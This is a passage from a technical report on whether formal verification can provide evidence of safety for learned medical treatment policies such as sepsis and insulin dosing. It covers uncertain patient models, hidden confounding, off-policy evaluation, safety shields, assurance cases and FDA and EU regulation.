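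After correcting the rules, Xie and Du used a logic solver to look for conflicts. Only 37 pairs of rules gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients, but 2,442 pairs clashed for patients who met the conditions of both. One guideline might recommend a drug to protect the kidneys while another advises against it because of low blood pressure. The solver can find these patients, but doctors have to decide which aim takes priority.

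Neither project produced temporal properties for a learned policy, and language models seem to handle timing poorly. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 aerospace requirements, and only 49 of its LTL formulas were correct. GPT-4o often missed timing that the text only implied. Newer models may well do better, but "if hypotension persists" also implies timing without stating it. A model that translated it as "if hypotension occurs" would produce the one-step rule, which penalises doctors for giving fluid first.

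Missing data also needs care, because the logic that Gupta and colleagues used treats any fact not on record as false. A patient with no recorded fluid total would count as having had none. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead allows a condition to be true, false, contradictory or unknown. The system also stores exclusions and priorities for each guideline, which correspond closely to the exceptions and rankings that clinicians supply. But a language model assigns the priorities, and Fan and colleagues measure the quality of the system's medical answers, not the accuracy of its rules.

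For now, language models look useful for drafting rules that clinicians then correct. Because 20% to 45% of the rules are wrong or incomplete, nobody should verify a policy against them unchecked. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) proposes a sensible division of work for hospital robots. Clinicians write the care pathway, software running outside the robot translates it into temporal logic, and the robot can evaluate the resulting formulas but not change them.

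Clinicians still need a way to check a formula they can't read. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers short explanations that link each part of a formula to the original sentence, and drawings that show the formula as a timeline. Example patients might work better. For the vasopressor rule, a team could describe one patient who stays at 58 mmHg for four hours after full fluid treatment, another who stays there for eight, and a third who has had no fluid. If the formula accepts a case that the clinicians consider unacceptable, or rejects one they consider acceptable, the team needs to revise it.

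## Does a proof about a patient model hold for patients?

Clinicians can use example patients to check that a formula means what they intended, but the model checker still tests the formula on patients in the model. The result holds for real patients only if the model's transition probabilities are close to the true ones. Verification can allow for error from too few records, but it can't detect the error that arises when doctors choose treatments for reasons missing from the records.

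### A hundred records in the middle state

In the four-state example, survival under a0 was 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Suppose the 0.8 comes from hospital records in which 80 of 100 patients survived from the middle state. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.88. If the other probabilities are exact, total survival lies between

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.722 = 0.805 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.878 = 0.915.

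A hospital that requires a survival probability of at least 0.85 would pass this policy on the estimate of 0.86, but the records don't guarantee that it meets the requirement. The policy meets it only if at least 78.6% of patients survive from the middle state. The hospital would need about 3,000 records, still showing 80% survival, to raise the lower end of the interval to 78.6%. A new sample could easily show slightly less than 80% survival, so the hospital would need about 6,000 records for an 80% chance of the policy passing.

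Intensive-care data rarely come close to this. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used records of 19,275 sepsis patients with an average of 13 four-hour steps each, or about 250,000 decisions. If these were spread evenly over 750 states and 25 actions, each state-action combination would have about 13 records. Doctors favour some treatments, so many combinations have far fewer.

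The ICU-Sepsis benchmark keeps an action in a state only if it has more than 20 records there, but 21 records provide little information about rare harm. If none of 21 patients collapsed after a treatment, the 95% interval for the risk of collapse runs from 0 to 16%.

### Checking against the worst case

A modeller can include this uncertainty by replacing each transition probability with a range, which gives an *interval MDP*. A *robust MDP* is more general and allows any set of probabilities. In both, the checker uses the least favourable probabilities allowed.

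Suppose a dose leads to death with probability 0.05 to 0.15, to shock with 0.2 to 0.4 and to recovery with 0.5 to 0.7. The opponent gives each outcome its minimum probability, which uses up 0.75, and then assigns the remaining 0.25 to the worst outcomes first, up to their maximums. This gives 0.15 for death, 0.35 for shock and 0.5 for recovery. The software does the same in every state, ranking the next states by how likely each is to end badly.

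In the four-state example, the worst case is 0.805 if only the middle state is uncertain. If the 0.3 probability were also estimated from 100 records, its interval would be 0.21 to 0.39 and the worst case would fall to 0.78. A policy that passes this check satisfies the property in every model whose probabilities lie within the ranges.

The ranges have to be wider in a large model, because a proof relies on all of them being right at once. The chain that Gross built for his sepsis policy has 35,045 transitions. To be 95% confident that all the ranges are right, he would have to divide the 5% allowance for error among them, which would widen the range for an event that never occurred in 21 records from 0–16% to 0–49%. Few clinical requirements would hold in the worst case with ranges that wide.

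*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends such checks to LTL, a logic that can express rules like "untreated at two steps in a row". Verification becomes harder when a transition's probability range includes both zero and positive values, because the transition may then be impossible. Hospital data would produce many of these ranges, because the range for any transition missing from the records starts at zero.

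### A shield built from samples

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use such ranges to build a shield. The shield starts with a risk budget, the highest acceptable probability of breaking the safety property. It allows a choice only if the risk that could follow fits within the remaining budget under the worst probabilities in the ranges.

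In the four-state example with 100 records for the middle state, the worst-case risk of death is 19.5% under a0 and 71.1% under a1. With a 20% limit on that risk, the shield would let a policy choose a1 at random at most about 1% of the time. If the limit were 15%, no choice would meet it, even though the estimated risk under a0 is only 14%. The hospital would have to collect more records before it could build a shield.

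If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy that obeys the shield satisfies the property during and after training. The experiments used ranges with 95% overall confidence. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, with an exact calculation, the shield permits every policy that is safe for all probabilities within the ranges.

That second result seems to contradict *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), which proves that no shield can both guarantee a probability limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a patient is equally likely to develop either of two complications, and each has a treatment option that always causes harm. With a 50% limit on harm, a policy may use the harmful option for one complication but not for both. When one complication occurs, the shield has no information about what the policy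 would have done for the other. The budget avoids this problem because the policy has to divide it among the possible next states in advance.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that hospital records don't meet. The researchers had a simulator that could sample every action in every state, and they drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. They also had to know either which transitions were possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition could have.

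The experiments covered media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with two versions of each, and none was medical. Shields built from single estimates often broke the safety limit when samples were few, while the robust shields kept to it. In one version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges too wide to build a robust shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and a policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of getting through 15 without a failure, so the tests add little evidence for the guarantee beyond the proof.

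Platelet ordering at a blood bank would be a much better medical candidate for formal verification than sepsis treatment. Demand for platelets doesn't depend on how many the bank orders, so a day's recorded demand is enough to work out what would have happened with any order size.

### When sicker patients get more treatment

A sepsis patient's records show only what happened under the treatment the doctor chose. Doctors usually give sicker patients more treatment, and sicker patients die more often. Severity of illness is therefore a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. An analyst can adjust for a confounder only if the records include it.

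Suppose one state contains equal numbers of mildly and severely ill patients whom the chart doesn't distinguish. A vasopressor raises survival from 90% to 95% in the mild group and from 40% to 50% in the severe group. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside, so they treat 10% of the mild group and 90% of the severe group.

| | Treat everyone | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|
| True survival | 72.5% | 65% |
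| Survival in the records | 54.5% | 85% |
| Range if hidden factors change the odds of treatment up to 2-fold | 41–66% | 78–89% |
| Range if hidden factors change the odds of treatment up to 9-fold | 30–75% | 47–92% |

The drug helps both groups, but in the records it appears to increase deaths. With 100 treated patients, the 95% interval for their survival is about 45% to 64%, which excludes the true figure of 72.5%. With 10,000, it is about 54% to 56%, so more data only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The sampling formula gives no reason to widen the interval enough to include 72.5%, because it accounts for the number of patients but not for what the doctors noticed.

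Gottesman and colleagues saw the effect in their sepsis policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high organ-failure scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) notes that nobody can verify from recorded data alone that there are no hidden confounders.

*Sensitivity analysis* replaces that assumption with a limit on how strong the hidden factors could be. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a range of possible values for a policy, whose width shows how far confounding could distort the estimate. The last two rows of the table apply this to the example. With a limit of 2, the ranges don't overlap, so an analyst would confidently recommend withholding a drug that works. A limit of 9 matches what the doctors did, since their odds of treating were 9 to 1 in the severe group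 and 1 to 9 in the mild group, against even odds overall. Both true values then fall inside their ranges, but the ranges overlap so much that an analyst can't tell from the records which policy is better.

This trade-off is common. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that bounds which avoid strong assumptions can be conservative. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) assumes a limit on confounding and searches for the policy with the best worst case within that limit. A model checker could use the same kind of limit in a robust MDP, which looks like the most natural way to include confounding in a proof. Clinicians would have to justify the limit, because it can't be estimated from the data.

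A simple version of this calculation for the large vasopressin study uses the *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result. The standard formula gives about 1.46 for the study's odds ratio of 0.81, and *ABC'S of AI* uses the same figure to illustrate the term. A hidden trait linked to both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 could therefore account for the whole benefit. A doctor's impression of how ill a patient is could easily be linked that strongly to both.

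Researchers can test methods for handling confounding in a simulator, where they know which information is hidden. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses a sepsis simulator in which 20% of patients have diabetes. The method chooses a cautious policy without data on which patients have diabetes. The researchers then evaluate the policy with that data restored, which they could not do with hospital records that lacked it.

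### Clusters that change from run to run

Clustering can lose an important measurement even when the records contain it. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' current measurements into 100 clusters and learned a treatment policy from them. They repeated the clustering four times on the same data from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

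Some of these disagreements may be between treatments that work almost equally well, so the policies' survival rates could be closer than the percentages suggest. But little could be inferred about the other policies from a proof about one, and the data give no reason to prefer one random starting point. A team could at least repeat the clustering, verify a policy for each version and report how much the results vary. Gross verified only one version of the sepsis model.

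Limiting the available actions can also distort a policy. When Gottesman and colleagues had a learner decide only when to intubate patients, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The overuse disappeared once it could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

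### The same state by two routes

In an MDP, all patients in the same state have the same probabilities of future outcomes, whatever happened to them before. Suppose that in the four-state example, 90% of patients who reach the middle state after a1 survive, but only 60% of those who reach it after a0 do. If doctors usually chose a1, two-thirds of the middle-state records might come from patients who had received it, and the average survival rate would be 80%, as before.

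A policy that always begins with a0 would send only the second group to the middle state. Its true survival would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, while the checker would still return 0.86. The model describes the doctors' mix of patients correctly, but the new policy changes the mix. Splitting the middle state into two states, one for each route, would correct the error.

In a real model, it is much harder to know which part of the patient's history matters. For a vasopressor, Gottesman and colleagues ask whether the state should contain the last dose, the total so far or every dose given. The right step length is also hard to know. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours because of concerns that the usual four-hour steps are too coarse and misrepresent how patients change.

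### Policies with a memory

A *partially observable MDP* separates the patient's true state from what the policy can observe. The policy can use the history of observations to judge which true state is likely. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* reports that a method of this kind already exists for sepsis.

In the earlier example, two-thirds of patients have a 95% chance of recovery and the rest have a 50% chance. If low blood pressure follows treatment in 10% of the stronger patients and 50% of the weaker ones, one low reading raises the probability that a patient belongs to the weaker group from 33% to 71% and lowers the expected chance of recovery from 80% to 63%. A second low reading changes these to 93% and 53%. A policy whose only input is the latest reading responds the same way in both situations.

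Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to prostate cancer in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*. In adaptive therapy, doctors pause a drug when the tumour has shrunk, so that the surviving drug-sensitive cells keep competing with the resistant ones. Under the usual rule, they pause treatment when PSA, a blood marker, falls below half its starting value and resume it when PSA returns to the starting value. Two patients with the same PSA can have different proportions of resistant cells, so the learned policy also uses past readings and treatments.

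In simulation, this policy increased the average time to cancer progression from 29.6 to 50.4 months. The simulation used the same model as training, with parameters that the original modellers had fitted to 32 patients. Random errors of up to about 20% in PSA removed a substantial part of the benefit. Training with such errors restored most of it, and training against unfavourable changes in tumour growth made the policy more reliable with almost no loss of performance when the model was right. This is good evidence of robustness in simulation, but Xie and colleagues didn't formally verify the policy.

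Verification would be difficult because the next action can depend on everything that has happened so far. Even with only ten possible PSA levels, 65 monthly visits with a yes-or-no treatment decision would produce about 10⁸⁴ possible histories. Heck and colleagues note that the induced Markov chain is infinite if the number of steps is unlimited.

Limiting the memory makes the chain finite. A counter, such as the one in the rule about consecutive untreated steps, adds few states, but a policy that remembered the last three states of Gross's 717-state model could require up to 369 million combinations. The model would also need probabilities for how the hidden state changes, which can't be estimated by counting transitions because the records don't contain the hidden states. Checking a policy with memory on an ordinary MDP would avoid the need for these probabilities, but it couldn't show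 whether the memory reveals hidden differences, because that model contains none.

### Care that has since changed

Sepsis models built from MIMIC-III describe patients treated between 2001 and 2012. The models' transition probabilities reflect both the recorded doses and all the other care the hospital gave at the time. Gottesman and colleagues, for example, model fluids and vasopressors but leave out antibiotics. If doctors now give antibiotics sooner, patients in the same state who receive the same doses of fluids and vasopressors may do better than the model predicts. The intervals would not account for this, because they measure only the uncertainty in estimating the effects of past care from the records.

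There is less published evidence on how much this matters than there is for confounding or clustering. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that changes in practice can make sepsis tools less accurate, but it doesn't measure the effect on a verified policy. A useful test would be to rebuild Gross's model from recent admissions and see how much the survival figure of 0.8751 changes.

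Moving a policy to different patients raises the same difficulty. In simulations by Kwon and colleagues, insulin policies kept new patients in the target range less often than the patients they were trained on. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined whether the AI Clinician could be useful in emergency departments, where pivotal moments in sepsis care occur. They say it is unclear whether the data collected there are adequate for RL.

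### Off-policy evaluation on 25 patients

Off-policy evaluation can work directly from patient records, without a table of transitions. Much of the field depends on such retrospective checks. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* counts 50 healthcare studies of offline RL published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied only on historical data, and three included a prospective trial in people.

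The main technique, *importance sampling*, gives each patient a weight. For every decision, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that the doctors would, then multiplies these ratios over the whole stay. If the new policy always makes the same choice in a given state, one mismatch reduces a patient's weight to zero. Even if doctors agreed with the policy 70% of the time, only about 1% of patients with 13 decisions would keep a nonzero weight.

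Gottesman and colleagues found that, on average, only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, and that these patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had a weight above zero. If 20 of 25 equally weighted patients survived, the margin of error on the survival rate would be about 16 percentage points.

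With enough data, basic importance sampling gives the right answer on average if the records include every confounder and doctors sometimes chose each treatment the policy recommends. Variants that reduce the random error can introduce bias. One of them ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, because of the same bias towards healthier patients that Komorowski and colleagues described in the AI Clinician dispute.

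A cruder check, which the AI Clinician's creators also used, is to see whether patients did best when their doctors' doses were close to the policy's. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared doctors' doses with a policy of random doses and with a policy of no treatment. Those colleagues included Komorowski and Celi, two of the AI Clinician's creators.

Gottesman and colleagues used a learned table of transitions to estimate how well a learned policy would perform. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100, and discounted later rewards. For stays of average length, a score of about 50 would mean that nobody died, but their estimate for the policy was about 70. A model checker given the same table and reward would have produced the same impossible figure, because it performs the same calculation. Comparing a verified result with what is medically possible is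 therefore an easy and necessary check.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a test in which researchers estimated a policy's performance from records produced by a sepsis simulator, using both importance sampling and a learned model. They then ran the policy in the simulator to check the estimates. The policy performed poorly, although the estimates had been optimistic.

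### Keeping the old policy unless the evidence is strong

*Seldonian* algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction, turn off-policy evaluation into a test that a new policy must pass. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, write the requirement as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns and g measures undesirable behaviour. In their RL version, g is above zero if the new policy causes more of that behaviour than the current one. The user chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the algorithm returns such a policy.

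The general design has three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to find a promising policy.
3. Use the other part to calculate a statistical bound on g. If the bound shows with enough confidence that the policy is acceptable, return it. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The second part of the data is not used to choose the policy, so a policy that looks good by luck in step 2 gets no advantage in step 3. In medicine, "no solution found" would normally mean keeping the current treatment.

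Thomas and colleagues tested their RL algorithm on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy was a *bolus calculator*, which recommends an insulin dose before a meal. Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* explains that a physician often personalises such a calculator. The algorithm's task was to adjust it without making low blood sugar more common. In 200 trials, it never made a change that made low blood sugar more common, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised it.

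Unlike model checking, this guarantee has the advantage of not requiring a correct model of the body. But the algorithm is only "quasi-Seldonian", meaning that it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that averages from limited data are normally distributed. A few rare, severe lows could make that approximation poor. The guarantee also only compares the replacement calculator's average with the current one's, so if the current calculator already causes too many lows, a replacement that causes just as many could pass. A model checker can test a policy against an absolute limit.

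The experiment's data were not confounded, because a known policy chose the doses. In hospital records, doctors choose the doses for reasons that may not be in the chart, so a harmful policy could pass the test in step 3 with high confidence. The data also have to represent future patients. Unless the new policy stayed close to what doctors already do, so few records would match its decisions throughout a long intensive-care stay that the algorithm would probably return "no solution found" almost every time.

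The risk of a harmful change grows when the algorithm is used repeatedly. If a hospital ran it every month with δ at 5%, and each run independently had the full 5% chance of making a harmful change, the chance of at least one in a year would be 46%. Dividing the 5% among the 12 runs would keep the yearly risk within 5%, but each change would need stronger evidence.

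## What evidence would hospitals and regulators accept?

A formal proof could be part of the evidence for a learned treatment policy, but it would not replace tests on patients. Neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor EU law requires a proof, and the FDA's guidance on decision support does not mention formal methods. A manufacturer with a proof therefore has to explain what it adds to the statistical tests and clinical studies.

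### The assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use and setting. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this dosing software is safe for adults on this ward", and splits it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also lists its assumptions so reviewers can challenge them.

For the vancomycin network, part of the case might look like this:

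| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The calculated concentration never exceeds the limit | Formal proof |
| The limit protects the kidneys | Clinical studies |
| The equations and constants fit the patient | Blood tests and pharmacokinetic studies |
| The doses cure the infection | A clinical trial |
| The patient receives the dose that the network chose | Software and equipment tests |
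| Doctors and nurses use the system as intended | Usability studies |

The proof supports only the first row, where it is better evidence than tests on any number of simulated patients. A failure in any other row could still harm a patient.

### A case for the artificial pancreas

In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) wrote a safety assurance case for the controller of an artificial pancreas. They divided it into two claims: that the dosing algorithm is safe if the glucose forecasts are accurate, and that the forecasts are accurate. They developed only the second claim, and did not examine how the forecaster behaves once installed in a device, which they left for later work.

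The study simulated 30 virtual patients for 40 days and excluded 10 whose data included negative glucose, which is impossible. It then trained a small network on the other 20 to forecast the next 30 minutes of glucose from the past hour of glucose, insulin and meals. The network's typical error was 3.03 mg/dL, well within the study's limit of 12.

Bagheri and colleagues used network verifiers to check whether a forecasting network obeyed rules from physiology, for example that glucose can't change by more than 40 mg/dL in five minutes. The network broke every rule. They conclude that a precise forecast does not necessarily come from a correct algorithm, so hospitals and regulators have good reason to want more evidence than a test score.

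Some of the rules were faulty too. One was supposed to express the delay between an insulin dose and its effect. As printed, it requires the first five forecasts after a large dose to be outside the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL and the sixth to be inside it. A patient whose glucose stayed in range throughout would break this rule. The same formula is also used for a different requirement, about when insulin in the blood peaks. The assurance case still describes the translation from requirements to formulas as exact. A clinician working through one example patient would probably have caught the mistake.

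The researchers next narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties held. For example, they proved that consecutive forecasts differ by at most 20 mg/dL when the past hour's glucose readings are between 109 and 180 mg/dL. That range contains no low readings, so the proof doesn't cover low blood sugar, the most urgent danger of an insulin pump.

The training data have a similar gap. Only 0.11% of readings were low, or about 21 hours in total for 20 patients over 40 days, yet the assurance case describes the data as including patients with frequent lows and highs. It does state that the data contain no exercise, no elderly patients and nobody over 118 kg. A reviewer can see these gaps beside the claims they weaken, which is the main advantage of the format.

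### When decision support counts as a device

US law does not treat all medical software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains four criteria that decision support must meet to fall outside the definition:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result.
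3. It supports a health professional's judgement without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

Under these criteria, software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluid may not be a device. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, and so is a calculator that tells a patient how much insulin to take. The AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device too, because it picks specific doses for patients who may need urgent treatment. The FDA considers a professional making a time-critical decision unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning.

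The guidance makes some allowance for software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This would rarely apply to a sepsis policy, because doctors disagree about the right dose.

A proof does little to satisfy the FDA's fourth criterion. A proof that at most 5% of patients will develop low blood pressure describes a whole population, but a doctor needs to know why the software recommends this dose for this patient. Gross's ranking of the inputs behind each choice comes closer to what the FDA wants, but wouldn't be enough alone.

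The regulatory status of a platelet-ordering policy is less clear. Under the guidance, the exclusion does not cover software used in the manufacture and transfusion of blood to help prevent disease. An ordering policy manages stock and doesn't choose blood for a patient, so its developer would need to ask the FDA whether it counts as such software.

### What a device application needs

For software that counts as a medical device, the most relevant text is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still a draft at the start of October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency intends to finalise it within 12 months, along with a separate draft on surgical robots.

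The FDA's draft guidance on AI has sections on risk assessment, data management, validation and monitoring, but none on formal verification. It encourages manufacturers who use novel validation methods to talk to the agency early, which would be the obvious time to present a proof. FDA guidance is non-binding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

A proof might be particularly useful to a manufacturer claiming that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Under the draft, an AI device can be equivalent to a conventional one with the same purpose if, among other conditions, it raises no different questions of safety. For the small network in Rodrigues and colleagues' insulin pilot, a proof that its doses never differ from the conventional algorithm's by more than a clinically trivial amount would be strong evidence of equivalence.

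Evidence from patients would still be necessary. MedTech Dive reports that Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, believes manufacturers should validate AI in the population that will use it. A model checker run on old hospital records can't do this.

The FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is exploring ways to assess these devices as educators assess clinicians, because nobody can test every input they might receive. Proofs could be useful for a dosing network with five numerical inputs, because a verifier can sometimes cover every input in a stated range. But the FDA's proposal follows benchmark tests with clinical confirmation, and a verified network would need that confirmation too.

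### Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation places closed-loop treatment systems in class III, its highest risk class. Software that only gives advice is also in class III if a decision based on it could cause death. A sepsis dosing policy would therefore probably face the strictest assessment even if a doctor approved every dose. The regulation requires software verification and validation that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't prescribe formal methods.

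The AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, including on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, but the EU has postponed them. These rules don't require a formal proof either, although a proof that small measurement errors never change a dose would be relevant to robustness.

### Retraining the policy

Retraining changes a network's weights, so a proof about the old network does not apply to the new one. Some of the other evidence can be reused.

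| Evidence | After retraining the policy | After updating the patient model |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Repeat | Repeat |
| Network verification | Repeat | Still valid, unless the property uses numbers from the model |
| Proof-assistant half of the vancomycin proof | Still valid | Valid for new constants, but not for new equations |
| Guard with a recoverable region | Still valid | Recalculate the region |

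Bagheri and colleagues' results show why verification must be repeated when the network changes. They checked the same properties on their small forecasting network and on a larger one with 128 and 64 neurons in its first two layers. Some properties held only for the small network, and others only for the larger one. Repeating the verification can also be slow. The verifier Nnenum stopped with an error on one property of the larger network, and Marabou took 16 days to prove it.

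Manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve some updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the agency's final guidance on these plans to 18 August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, so the manufacturer needs no new application for each approved change (Maynard Nexsen, *The AI in SaMD Trifecta*). But the manufacturer must make the changes exactly as specified, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). A change that can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new submission.

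Formal verification suits this arrangement because a property and a limit make a clear acceptance criterion. The plan would also have to specify the patient model or the range of inputs, the verifier and its version, and the time allowed. An unfinished check should count as a failure. Bagheri and colleagues narrowed the ranges in their research until the network passed, and the plan should not allow this for a new network.

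A plan that allowed the patient model to be updated with new hospital records would need further criteria, since a policy could otherwise pass just because the updated model predicted better outcomes. The plan should also test how well the policy treats patients, because a limit on overdosing doesn't rule out undertreatment.

### Advice that a clinician can refuse

When software recommends a dose, the clinician who orders it is normally responsible for the decision, although the manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. A closed-loop device delivers a dose before anyone reviews it, so its manufacturer has to control more of the risk through design, and the hospital has to make sure staff can notice a problem and take over.

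A clinician's right to refuse also changes what a proof covers. In the four-state example, a policy that always begins with a0 gives a survival probability of 0.86. If doctors replaced a0 with a1 for a random 10% of patients, survival would fall to

0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.806.

If the policy instead recommended a1 and doctors corrected it half the time, the probability of survival would rise from 0.32 to 0.59. A model checker can analyze the doctors and the software together as one probabilistic policy, but someone must first estimate when doctors refuse the software's recommendations.

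Studies differ widely on how often clinicians follow a policy's recommendations. Physicians accepted nearly every recommendation in Ying and colleagues' insulin trial, while endocrinologists in Wang and colleagues' earlier bedside study rejected more than a fifth. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, intensive-care clinicians often followed part of a sepsis recommendation and rejected or delayed the rest. If a doctor accepts the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, the patient receives a combination that the policy may never choose and the model checker may never have examined.

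A high acceptance rate can mean that the advice is good or that clinicians have stopped questioning it. The FDA calls over-reliance on a machine's suggestions *automation bias*. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the software gave no prompt, and it gets worse when they must act quickly. A doctor's approval is therefore a weaker safeguard for a vasopressor dose in an emergency than for tomorrow's insulin dose. A manufacturer could measure the problem by including deliberately dangerous recommendations in simulated cases and counting how many clinicians catch.

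### Pumps and pacemakers

Conventional medical devices offer some precedents. Bagheri and colleagues note that the FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps suggests submitting an assurance case, and that other researchers have written one for a generic pump. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, working with FDA staff, modelled the software of a generic painkiller pump, checked the model against safety requirements and generated code from it. Boston Scientific released the specification of an older pacemaker for researchers to try formal methods on.

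These projects show that formal methods can work on medical software, but not that regulators will accept a proof about a learned policy. Engineers can write down a pacemaker's rules, such as how long to wait for a heartbeat before delivering a pulse, and check the software against them, but nobody can write down the correct vasopressor dose for every patient.

Regulators have accepted devices that adjust insulin automatically. Bagheri and colleagues list four of these artificial pancreas systems with approval in the US, Europe or both. One of them, Tandem's Control-IQ, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead with simple linear regression, which is far easier to inspect than a neural network. A manufacturer may get approval more easily by simplifying its policy than by verifying a complicated one.

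### Who would do the work?

Computing will probably be a small part of the cost. Bagheri and colleagues ran their experiments on a machine with an ordinary desktop processor and about 16 GB of memory. People are the scarce resource, since a team needs clinicians to define harm, a specialist to write and check the properties, a statistician to judge the patient model and, for drug doses, a pharmacologist.

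Few hospitals have all these people, so the manufacturer would normally have to produce the proof. The hospital could ask the manufacturer to state each property in plain language, give example patients for whom it holds and for whom it fails, and describe the patients whose data were used to build the model. The hospital could then run the policy silently and compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions before anyone acts on the recommendations.

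The hospital could also check the model's assumptions against its own patients. Suppose the survival rate for patients in the middle state is 80% in the manufacturer's model, but only 288 of the hospital's last 400 such patients (72%) survived. The standard error is two percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The policy's survival probability at that hospital would be closer to 0.80 than to the verified 0.86, even though nobody had changed the software.
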